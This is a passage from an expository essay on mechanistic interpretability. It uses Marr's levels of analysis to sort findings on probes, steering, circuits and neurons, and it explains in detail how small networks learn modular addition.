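Bechtel and Shagrir read Marr as separating what a system computes from why that function suits its surroundings. Next-token prediction is a good answer to the second question. A shop uses a cash register to help make money, but "makes money" is a poor description of the function the register computes. Similarly, "predicts the next token" explains why being able to find state capitals would help a model, but it doesn't describe that ability.

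The ability also has to be described carefully. When a model correctly completes the sentence about John and Mary at the store with "Mary", it could be naming the recipient or naming whoever has been mentioned only once. The two descriptions give different answers for "Mary went to the store with John. John was thirsty, so she gave a drink to", where the recipient is John but the name that occurs only once is Mary. Training rewards the right word in both cases, so the first description fits the training objective better. The mechanism might still compute the second, and only experiments on the model can show whether it does.

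### Kelly's middle-level theory

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly makes a general argument about this gap between objective and mechanism: a training objective constrains a system but doesn't describe the system that satisfies it. He accepts that the common description of language models as pattern-matching engines fits their training objective. He compares it to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain why the river carved the landscape it did.

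When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin", the loss is the same whether it first identified the state as Texas or associated Dallas directly with Austin. Many mechanisms could satisfy the objective equally well on that question.

Kelly then considers three ways of describing language models. Treating them as sequence predictors leaves out their internal organisation. Treating them as collections of circuits identifies the parts without explaining how they combine. Treating them as something like minds describes their behaviour without giving a mechanism. Kelly wants a "middle-level theory" that would connect these descriptions and explain why predicting text produces rich representations, how local mechanisms combine to produce the behaviour of the whole model, how representations contribute to outputs, and why some structures appear suddenly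 during training.

These requirements go beyond Marr's middle level, as Kelly acknowledges. How mechanisms combine and how representations contribute to outputs are algorithmic questions, but why training produces certain structures, sometimes suddenly, is a question about where the algorithm came from. The steps for adding with carrying are the same no matter who built the register or how they chose those steps. By asking for both kinds of explanation, Kelly makes it seem that interpretability has found less at the middle level than it has. Yet he describes the indirect-object circuit, which handles the John and Mary sentence, as "an algorithm, in Marr's sense".

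Kelly proposes "large-scale representational compression systems" as the missing category for language models. On this view, a model encodes the concepts and relations expressed in language into a compact form from which it can predict text. He thinks the category addresses the richness of the representations, partly explains combination and outputs, and does little to explain sudden appearances.

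Even this may be too generous, because every good predictor is also a good compressor, whatever happens inside it. Someone with a model that assigns probability p to the correct next token can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit when p is one half and 3 bits when p is one eighth, so a better predictor yields a smaller file. "Compression system" may therefore have the same fault that Kelly finds in "pattern matching".

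Kelly anticipates this and distinguishes compressing text from compressing the conceptual structure that the text expresses, saying that he means the latter. This narrows the claim, but it is still about what a model represents and doesn't specify the steps the model takes. A model that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a model that goes straight from Dallas to Austin could both be representational compression systems.

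Kelly also appeals to a principle from cybernetics, W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator needs at least as much internal variety as the situations it has to handle. He infers that a model must have rich representations to predict something as varied as human language. He concedes that the law sets only a lower bound and doesn't determine which structures will develop. A large enough lookup table would also have plenty of variety, so the law alone doesn't show that a model has concepts.

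### Sorting findings by what they claim

The frameworks often put the same finding at different levels. Ku and colleagues put both circuits and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to re-express a model's activations as a few active features from a long list.) Kelly counts both as evidence about the algorithmic level, while He and colleagues put circuits at the implementation level and sparse autoencoders at the algorithmic level.

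Some of this disagreement arises because Ku and colleagues largely sort findings by method. They assign behavioural experiments to the algorithmic level and studies of a network's internals to the implementation level. For example, GPT-3 rates musical notes an octave apart as especially similar, which they treat as algorithmic evidence. Other researchers have looked inside networks and found circular patterns of activation for things that come in cycles, which Ku and colleagues assign to the implementation level. Yet both findings concern how a network represents something that repeats, and the level of such a claim shouldn't depend on whether researchers looked inside the network to test it.

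An example from He et al. suggests that it is better to sort findings by what they claim. The claim that a model can complete sentences grammatically is computational. The claim that it first finds the subject, then works out whether the subject is singular or plural, then picks the matching verb is algorithmic. The claim that a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number is about implementation. We can check a claim's level by imagining a second network that follows the same steps using different heads and neurons. The algorithmic claim would still be true of the second network, but the claim about particular neurons would not.

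By this test, a property that researchers decode with a probe belongs at the implementation level. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a token is a noun or a verb, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, those activations contain the information, but the network may never use it. A powerful enough probe could predict from a cash register's digits whether the total is prime, although the register never uses that property.

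Davies and Khakzar describe a long-running debate about how powerful a probe should be. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of activations, may miss information that the network encodes in a more complicated way, but a powerful probe may learn to do the task itself. In their extreme example, researchers train a language model to write captions from the activations of a trained image network. The language model is formally a probe, but much of the content of the captions comes from the language model rather than the image network.

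Probes can also produce spurious findings. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that standard statistics identified brain regions that seemed to respond. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. Researchers should therefore at least compare a probe's performance on a trained network with its performance on an untrained one. To support an algorithmic claim, they also have to show that later steps in the network use the information the probe finds.

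In steering experiments, researchers add a direction to a network's activations and see whether the output changes, for example whether the model becomes more honest or plays a role. If it does, later parts of the network respond to the direction, so a feature that steers behaviour is a reasonable candidate for a representation at the algorithmic level. But the experiment doesn't show what normally produces the feature or which steps connect it to the output.

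Steering a model with a feature may not settle what the feature represents. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained pairs of directions that each steered towards their own task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. These results show that an effect at one strength is weak evidence about what a direction means, though they don't show that ordinary features behave this way, because Hewitt trained the directions to have these effects.

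Induction heads are harder to place, because the term covers both a rule and the parts that carry it out. The rule is that if token A was followed by B earlier in the text, the model should predict B when A appears again. If a story mentions "Mrs Pemberton" and a later sentence reaches "Mrs", the model should predict "Pemberton". Carrying out this rule normally takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head marks each position with the token that came before it. The later head, which is the induction head proper, attends to a position marked with the current token and copies the token there.

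The marking, searching and copying belong at the algorithmic level, because another network could carry out the same steps with different heads. The particular heads belong at the implementation level. Ku and colleagues, who list induction heads under implementation, and Kelly, who calls them an algorithm, are each right about one part of the finding. The rule leaves out how the model handles conflicts between possible next words. For example, the story may also contain a Mrs Patel, and other heads will be promoting different words.

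The indirect-object circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues found in the smallest version of GPT-2 in 2022, comes closest to an explanation at all three levels. Kelly reports that it has 26 attention heads in seven classes, and the list of heads belongs at the implementation level. At the algorithmic level, the circuit detects the repeated name, inhibits it and copies the remaining one. At the computational level, it supplies the recipient's name, at least on sentences like the one about John and Mary.

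These steps don't account for every head, though. Some heads take over the copying when researchers disable the usual ones, and others make the right answer less likely. A programmer implementing the three steps would have no reason to include either kind. The steps also don't explain why the circuit breaks down when the syntax changes slightly, which suggests that they are stated too generally.

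### Finding a part is not finding a step

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, praise the work on the indirect-object circuit for breaking the circuit down into functional parts. They think researchers too often stop after finding a neuron or circuit that causally affects a behaviour, and treat its location as the explanation. They call the result an incomplete mechanism.

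Cutting a cash register's power cable stops it from adding, but this shows only that addition depends on the cable, not that the cable adds. Likewise, if removing a component stops a model from answering questions about capitals, the component may look up capitals, recognise that the text contains a question, or just keep the activations within a range that later layers can handle.

Vilas and colleagues give the example of factual recall in a GPT model. Researchers traced it to the model's middle MLP layers, which suggested that editing those layers could change a fact. Later work found that locating a fact did not guarantee that editing there would have the intended effect. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the earlier researchers had misdescribed what the layers do, because nobody had spelled out step by step how the model arrives at its answer.

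Neuroscientists likewise knew for a long time which brain circuits are involved in speech, but came to understand what the parts of those circuits do only after working out what steps speech processing might require. Vilas and colleagues conclude that work at each level should guide the search at the others. Knowing a component's location does narrow down the possible steps, since researchers can look at what information the component receives and sends on. But they have not identified an algorithm until they have described what the component does with that information.

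### Are neurons the right units?

Researchers also disagree about which parts to look for. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that people could find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between its neurons. It also helped turn the field away from neurons, because it described some that seemed to respond to unrelated things, most famously one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

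Cammarata now thinks this evidence was misread. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, he argues that the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. In language models, he finds neurons that come to detect more patterns during training. One first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen how it developed.

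Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in the language model Qwen3-32B, and estimates that roughly 90% of these cases have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He acknowledges how much these figures depend on what one counts as a single job. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

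These comments predate the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which provides more evidence. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On each pass through the model, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons they were testing, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

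That is a fairly easy test. A harder one was to remove a neuron and fill in its strong activations with values a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

Hilton could be right even if Cammarata's percentages are too, because someone can understand most of a network's neurons individually and still not understand the algorithm they carry out together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply from inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Each neuron may be easy to describe, but an explanation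 that lists all the active ones gets longer as models grow.

The neuron work does bring descriptions of neurons closer to the algorithmic level, because of the form they take. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, an MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. If x is the residual stream, aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its vector, then an MLP layer performs

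x ← x + Σ aᵢ(x) wᵢ

Each term resembles a small rule with a condition and an action, such as promoting the name "John" in contexts of a certain kind. Older descriptions of neurons mostly covered the condition, by listing the texts that make a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap also look at the action, and Tigges and colleagues describe neurons mainly by what they do within circuits. In their companion piece, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers may not need a new dictionary for each layer. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

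The rules may be easier to read than the variables they work on. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects networks to compress many features into the residual stream but not into MLP neurons, partly because the residual stream needs compression much more and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. That would fit the Tracr experiments, in which variables came to share directions once the researchers compressed the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, much of the older picture still holds despite the late-2026 results on neurons.

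Neurons with clear functions weaken one of Kelly's premises, that the match between single neurons and single concepts is "systematically wrong". But his main argument requires only that training gives a network some internal organisation that the objective doesn't determine, and these neurons are an example of that.

### Do the levels blur in a network?

If neurons are the right units, the distinction between algorithm and implementation might seem to disappear, because both would be described in terms of the same neurons. When researchers use a sparse autoencoder, they describe the algorithm in terms of features and need a translation between those features and the network's neurons.

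Lindsey and colleagues used features in Claude to explain how it names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Arora and colleagues used neurons in Llama to explain the same task. Both found a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. That route can be described without mentioning either model's features or neurons, so it belongs at the algorithmic level. The comparison is imperfect because Arora and colleagues already knew the earlier result when they chose and grouped the neurons by hand. Still, it supports Vilas and colleagues, who treat the choice between neurons and directions as a choice within the implementation level.

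Ku and colleagues raise a broader worry about their own framework: neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. In an ordinary computer, the program and the chip are easy to tell apart because the same chip can run a different program. In a network, the weights determine both the steps and which parts carry them out, so changing one also changes the other.

One response is that the weights are themselves a kind of program, since a company can run the same weight file on different processors. Kelly similarly describes the implementation level as transformers doing matrix multiplications on parallel hardware. On that view, the weights fully specify the algorithm and there is nothing left to find, which is the trivial answer that Davies and Khakzar warned about. The boundary between the algorithmic and implementation levels can move with the question, as it did for the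 convolutional network in the Atari player, but it can still be clear for each question. Someone asking how a model finds capitals can treat the weights and activations as the implementation, while someone choosing processors can treat the weights as the program.

He and colleagues recommend that every study state which level its main claim concerns. Their example of deception shows why. At the computational level, researchers have to decide what counts as lying for a language model. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how it combines the two. At the implementation level, they ask which layers and heads are involved. Someone who skipped the first question might find a neuron that promotes false statements and call it a deception neuron, when it was actually helping the model write fiction. This mistake is possible even if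 the algorithmic and implementation levels are hard to separate.

Even if findings are clearly labeled by level, a network may have no algorithmic-level description to find. It might compute a well-defined function through so many interacting influences that any description simpler than the weights is badly inaccurate. This is Marr's Type 2 case, and it is the version of the blurring objection that should worry interpretability researchers most. The indirect-object circuit falls between this case and a clean algorithm. Three steps explain a good deal of what it does, but they don't account for the leftover heads, and the explanation fails on slightly different sentences.

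## Has any learned algorithm been written out in full?

The closest case is addition modulo a prime number. Adding modulo 113 is like adding on a clock with 113 hours. 50 + 80 makes 130, which is one full turn plus 17, so the answer is 17. A small network can learn this in minutes, and researchers understand how such networks do it in more detail than they understand any other learned ability. They still disagree about whether separately trained networks all use the same method.

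### The delayed jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to take in two numbers and score each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

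The network first converts each input number into a list of 128 values, its embedding. Nanda and colleagues took the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 112 in order and applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a series of numbers as a sum of waves. A random series would need all 56 available frequencies. The embeddings made significant use of only six, and the later parts of the network used five of those, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles as the input goes from 0 to 113.

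### From waves to a sum

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues read from the weights has four steps. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113.

In the first step, the embedding turns the input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b. With k = 14, adding 1 to a number moves its point 14/113 of a turn, or about 44.6°. Leaving out whole turns, 50 lands at 70.1° and 80 lands at 328.1°.

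In the second step, the attention and MLP layers combine the two points using standard trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 50 and 80, the first line gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, and the second gives 0.619. These are the coordinates of the point at 38.2°, which is 70.1° + 328.1° minus a full turn. The network needs no separate step to subtract 113, because adding 113 to a number moves its point through k full turns, back to where it started.

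In the third step, the network compares this point with the point for each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, the weights can store them, and the comparison is just a weighted sum.

Finally, the network adds up the results for its five frequencies:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52

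When c = 17, a+b−c is 113, so every wave has completed a whole number of cycles and every cosine is 1. For any other answer, at least some of the cosines are below 1. The table shows the terms for three candidates, rounded to two decimal places. It weights all five frequencies equally, although the real network weights some more than others.

| Frequency k | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
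| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Score | 5.00 | −1.97 | 2.59 |

In principle, one frequency would be enough, because with k = 14 alone, 17 scores 1 and every other number scores less. But 9 and 25 both score 0.998, because eight steps of 44.6° come to almost exactly one turn, and a tiny error could put either of them ahead. Other frequencies have different near misses, so adding the scores together puts 17 well ahead. With all five frequencies, the closest competitors are 1 and 33, which are each 16 away from the right answer, while 18, which is only 1 away, scores far lower. Someone who makes a mistake when adding by carrying is more likely to be out by 10. This difference fits Marr's suggestion that the way an algorithm fails can help identify it.

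### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network to test whether the waves in its weights were a by-product of something else. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. The account also implies that the output depends on just ten directions in the MLP activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

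Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing the activations of all 433 with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy.

These results are strong, but an explanation that does better than the network is not an exact description of it. The parts the researchers removed had some effect, even if it was slightly harmful. The other 79 neurons also fit the formula less well. Nanda and colleagues found what the network mostly does and showed that this was enough to solve the task.

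Their account also explained the delayed jump. They went back through training and measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied increasingly on the waves, though its accuracy on unseen sums hardly moved. The jump came only in a third phase, when weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removed what the network had memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes the memorised solution as noise that had been drowning out the general one. Test accuracy alone would not have shown that the algorithm had been forming for thousands of passes before the jump.

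### A different way to add

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks always learn this algorithm, which they call the Clock. It requires multiplying a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b. Attention makes this possible because a head's attention weights depend on the input. They trained some transformers with constant attention, so that the attention layer could only add the two embeddings. These networks still learned to add perfectly, modulo 59, but by a procedure they call the Pizza.

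A 12-hour clock shows how it works. The pairs 12 and 1, 10 and 3, and 5 and 8 all add up to 1 o'clock. The midpoint of a straight line drawn between 12 and 1 on the rim lies in the direction of half past twelve from the centre. The midpoint for 10 and 3 lies in the same direction but nearer the centre, and the midpoint for 5 and 8 lies in the opposite direction. All three midpoints are on one straight line through the centre, and each of the twelve possible answers has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer by averaging the two embeddings and detecting which line the result is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

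In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The angle here is half of what the network needs, and it may point the wrong way along the line. Doubling it fixes both problems, since 15° and 195° both become 30°, the position of 1 o'clock. Doubling an angle doesn't require multiplying the inputs together. For example, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and neurons can easily compute absolute values. Most of these networks use ReLU neurons, which replace negative sums with zero, and |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The final score for each frequency is

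|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. The factor is a weakness because it can make different sums indistinguishable. For example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ. Using several frequencies helps, because inputs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

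Researchers can use the same factor to tell the procedures apart. Both 50 + 80 and 65 + 65 equal 17 modulo 113. With the five frequencies in the table, the Clock gives 17 a score of 5 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 5 for 65 + 65 but 3.88 for 50 + 80.

Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the distance between the inputs doesn't affect the right answer's score. A network with constant attention got 0.17 and one with ordinary attention got 0.85. They also compared how sensitive the scores were to small changes in each input's embedding. The two sensitivities should match in the Pizza, because averaging treats both inputs alike, but generally not in the Clock. Their similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention. When the researchers cut the constant-attention network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell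 to 32.8%, and it failed at particular distances between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts.

They then gradually varied the strength of attention and found a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock, at a point that depended on the network's width. Some networks seemed to combine the two. Naming a single algorithm is harder still because only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained had circular embeddings, and the figure was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Their threshold for counting an embedding as circular was strict, so some of the others may have been close to circular. But some embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the algorithms behind these for future work.

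### Filling in the MLP layer

Nanda and colleagues had shown that the MLP layer's output contains waves in a+b, and Zhong and colleagues had run the layer on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. Neither group had explained how the layer's few hundred ReLU neurons compute this.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out what each neuron computes in networks with constant attention. Each neuron has a main frequency w and a phase φ, which sets where in the cycle its wave begins. Leaving aside the Pizza factor, the neuron's activation is roughly ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)]. The neuron then adds to the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ), so its output phase is twice its input phase. The phases of neurons that share a frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

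Adding up the contributions of these neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve by dividing it into rectangles, with one rectangle for each neuron. With infinitely many neurons, the total would be an integral over all the phases from −π to π, which has an exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c))

The right-hand side is the wave that the network needs. A few hundred neurons together closely approximate it, though no single neuron computes it. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the estimate was off by 3% to 5%.

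They could not fully explain why it was so accurate. Working from the weights alone, without trying every input, they could guarantee only an error below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. They attributed this to not understanding how the network arranges its rectangles, some of which overlap while others leave gaps. The pattern was also less tidy in some networks. Of 151 networks that they trained from different random starting weights, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron they counted. In those 100, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

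Yip and colleagues also found that the scores of a network that supposedly used the Pizza fitted the Clock's formula better, with the Clock explaining 98% of the variation and the Pizza 86%. This happens because most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. The wave adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)), which raises the right answer's score most when the two inputs are opposite each other on the main circle, where the Pizza fails. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles of this kind in the embeddings but thought they contributed little to the final predictions.

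### Do separate networks find the same algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10, the only one below 91 on both lists.

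This can't work exactly for 113, which is prime, but the waves do something similar. With k = 14, the numbers that score almost as well as 17 are a few steps of 8 away, such as 1, 9, 25 and 33. With k = 35, they are a few steps of 42 away, such as 46, 59, 88 and 101. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets. Each frequency narrows the answer to one of these sets, and the right answer is the number all the sets share.

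McCracken and colleagues tested this account on multilayer perceptrons and transformers with up to four layers. In the first layer, almost every neuron responded to a simple wave in a plus a simple wave in b. They also proved that a number of frequencies that grows with the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones, and the trained networks followed this pattern closely. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide it exactly, though often only one of these, alongside others that don't.

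This need not contradict Zhong and colleagues, because the two groups compare networks at different levels of detail. Marr's algorithmic level doesn't fix how finely to describe the representations and steps. If a decimal cash register and a binary one both add column by column and carry, they follow the same algorithm on a coarse description but different algorithms on a finer one. Zhong and colleagues ask how a network combines two points on a circle. McCracken and colleagues ask which sets of numbers the neurons pick out and how many frequencies the network needs, and they accept that the low-level computations may differ greatly. Their description covers more networks but predicts less about each one. For instance, it doesn't imply that a network will be less confident in its answer to 50 + 80 than to 65 + 65.

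In a later paper that contradicts Zhong and colleagues, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock as originally described doesn't occur in practice. They downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at the values the neurons receive just before they fire. These values should trace out a circle if the network uses the Clock, because adding two angles always gives another point on the circle, and fill a disc if it averages the points. They filled a disc in both kinds of network. The neurons in both were also most active when the two inputs were close together, which was supposed to identify a Pizza. The researchers then trained hundreds of new networks and found that those with constant attention and those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable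 on this measure.

The result from Yip and colleagues may partly explain why the original tests separated the two kinds of network so clearly. If a network that averages its inputs can still produce Clock-like scores, then those scores are weak evidence that the network adds angles in the way the Clock describes. This does not explain the uneven sensitivities to the two inputs, which are harder to reconcile with plain averaging. Still, direct evidence about what reaches the neurons should count for more than an inference from the scores, and it suggests that the two kinds of network have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought.

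In at least one exception, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues gave a network without attention the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them first. The network kept the two angles separate, and its neurons' inputs formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The researchers treat this as part of the same family because flattening the torus in a certain way gives the disc. Whether it is the same algorithm depends partly on how coarse a description one accepts.

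At the finest level, separate training runs differ. The 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained mostly used between three and five main frequencies, and these were spread roughly evenly over all possible values across the networks. A network with a different set of frequencies from the one in the table would have different near misses.

How widely these findings apply also depends on the level of description. *A Toy Model of Universality* extended the account of Nanda and colleagues to other groups, which are mathematical systems of operations that can be combined and undone, such as ways of shuffling a list. McCracken and colleagues report that another team reverse-engineered networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. McCracken's team sees this as support for its own, more general description, but has not tested that description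 on the many groups between simple addition and shuffling. Diffusion models, a different type of network that produces an output by gradually removing noise, also seem to use the trigonometric identities, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026).

### Why training produces waves

Describing the waves identifies the network's parts but doesn't explain why they are there. Several papers from 2026 partly explain this, at least for simple networks with one layer of neurons and no attention.

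He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained such a network, with 512 neurons, to add modulo 23. Each neuron's weights start out random, containing a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies, and end up following a single wave. For a simplified version of the network with small starting weights, they proved that the frequencies within a neuron initially grow independently. A frequency grows faster if it is already strong and if its output phase is close to twice its input phase, the same doubling that Yip and colleagues observed. Training also brings the phases closer to this relation. Growth therefore accelerates, and the frequency that starts with the best combination of strength and phase comes to dominate the neuron. This would explain why different random starting weights lead to different frequencies.

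The same paper shows how the neurons correct one another. In the simplified network, neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, so the Pizza factor is squared too. The scores then split into three waves:

cos²(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b−c)) = ½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c))

Adding these up over every frequency gives a tall peak at the right answer and two peaks about half as high at 2a and 2b. For 50 + 80 modulo 113, the tall peak would be at 17 and the smaller ones at 100 and 47. The five-frequency Clock has its next-highest peaks at 1 and 33, so the two networks would tend to make different mistakes, even though both use waves.

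He, Wang and colleagues also changed the neurons' activation function after training. A network trained with ReLU still got every sum right when they replaced ReLU with the absolute value or the square, but its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance, when they used x or x³. The algorithm needs a function that treats positive and negative inputs partly alike, and many functions meet that requirement. In Marr's terms, the choice among them is a difference in implementation.

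Their analysis starts by rewriting the weights as waves, which makes sense only if one already expects waves to matter. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the training data instead. When the first input is 1, the answer for every second input b is b + 1, and when it is 2, the answer is b + 2. Each value of the first input therefore shifts the whole circle of numbers by that amount. Waves are the patterns that a shift changes only in phase. Wang and colleagues show that, early in training and with small weights, the main part of the gradient consists of these shifts, so it acts on each wave separately. They also apply the method to another operation, XOR, and their experiments show the frequency it predicted.

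In their account, weight decay shrinks a neuron to nothing unless one of the neuron's waves grows fast enough. They gave 10% of the training sums random answers and varied the strength of the weight decay. With no weight decay, the network memorised everything and failed on new sums. With a little, it learned both the rule and the wrong answers. With five times as much, it followed the rule and ignored the wrong answers, and with ten times as much it learned nothing useful.

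*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from addition to finite groups in general. It proves that, from random starting weights, training almost always drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, the counterpart of a single frequency. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) adds that networks tend to learn the simpler representations first. This order is hard to see when networks combine only two elements, but becomes clear with longer sequences.

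None of this work fully explains the one-layer transformer that started this line of research. That transformer used five frequencies, while the network in the theory of addition uses all of them. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trainable embedding or a second layer of neurons is enough to make a network use a few frequencies instead of all of them, but they say they don't know why.

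### What made this case tractable

Researchers knew which function the network computed before they analyzed it. They could also run it on all 12,769 inputs and check their explanation against every case. Neither is possible for a language model, because nobody has a formula for the right next word and there are far too many possible inputs to test.

Nanda and colleagues also had a suitable mathematical tool in Fourier analysis. It fits modular addition so well that a handful of frequencies stood out when they applied it to the embeddings. Even slightly different tasks are harder to analyze. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studied other operations in modular arithmetic and notes that not all of them have a known analytical algorithm to look for. It relies instead on indirect measures, such as how few frequencies the weights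 contain.

The network was trained on only one task, and weight decay had removed most of what it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more circuits on much harder tasks, and that even this analysis took a lot of manual work. A language model that can add uses the same weights for thousands of other abilities, and retraining it a hundred times to see which parts of the solution recur would be far too expensive.

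Even with these advantages, the explanation is incomplete. Nobody has properly analysed the non-circular networks, and McCracken and colleagues still can't say how many neurons each frequency needs. For an ability like naming state capitals, researchers don't yet know what, if anything, would play the role of the Fourier transform.

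## Do larger networks run single algorithms or many partial rules?

Waves also appear when language models do ordinary addition, but researchers disagree about how the models use them. A language model learns addition from books, web pages and code while learning many other things, so there is less reason to expect one clean procedure than in a small network trained on a single task. It might instead rely on many heuristics, which are partial rules that give useful evidence on some inputs but don't solve the task alone. For example, the rule that an even number plus an odd number is odd eliminates half the possible answers to 36 + 59.

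### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such rules in four open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They prompted the models with bare addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 − 68 =". They used only numbers that each model treats as a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer at once.

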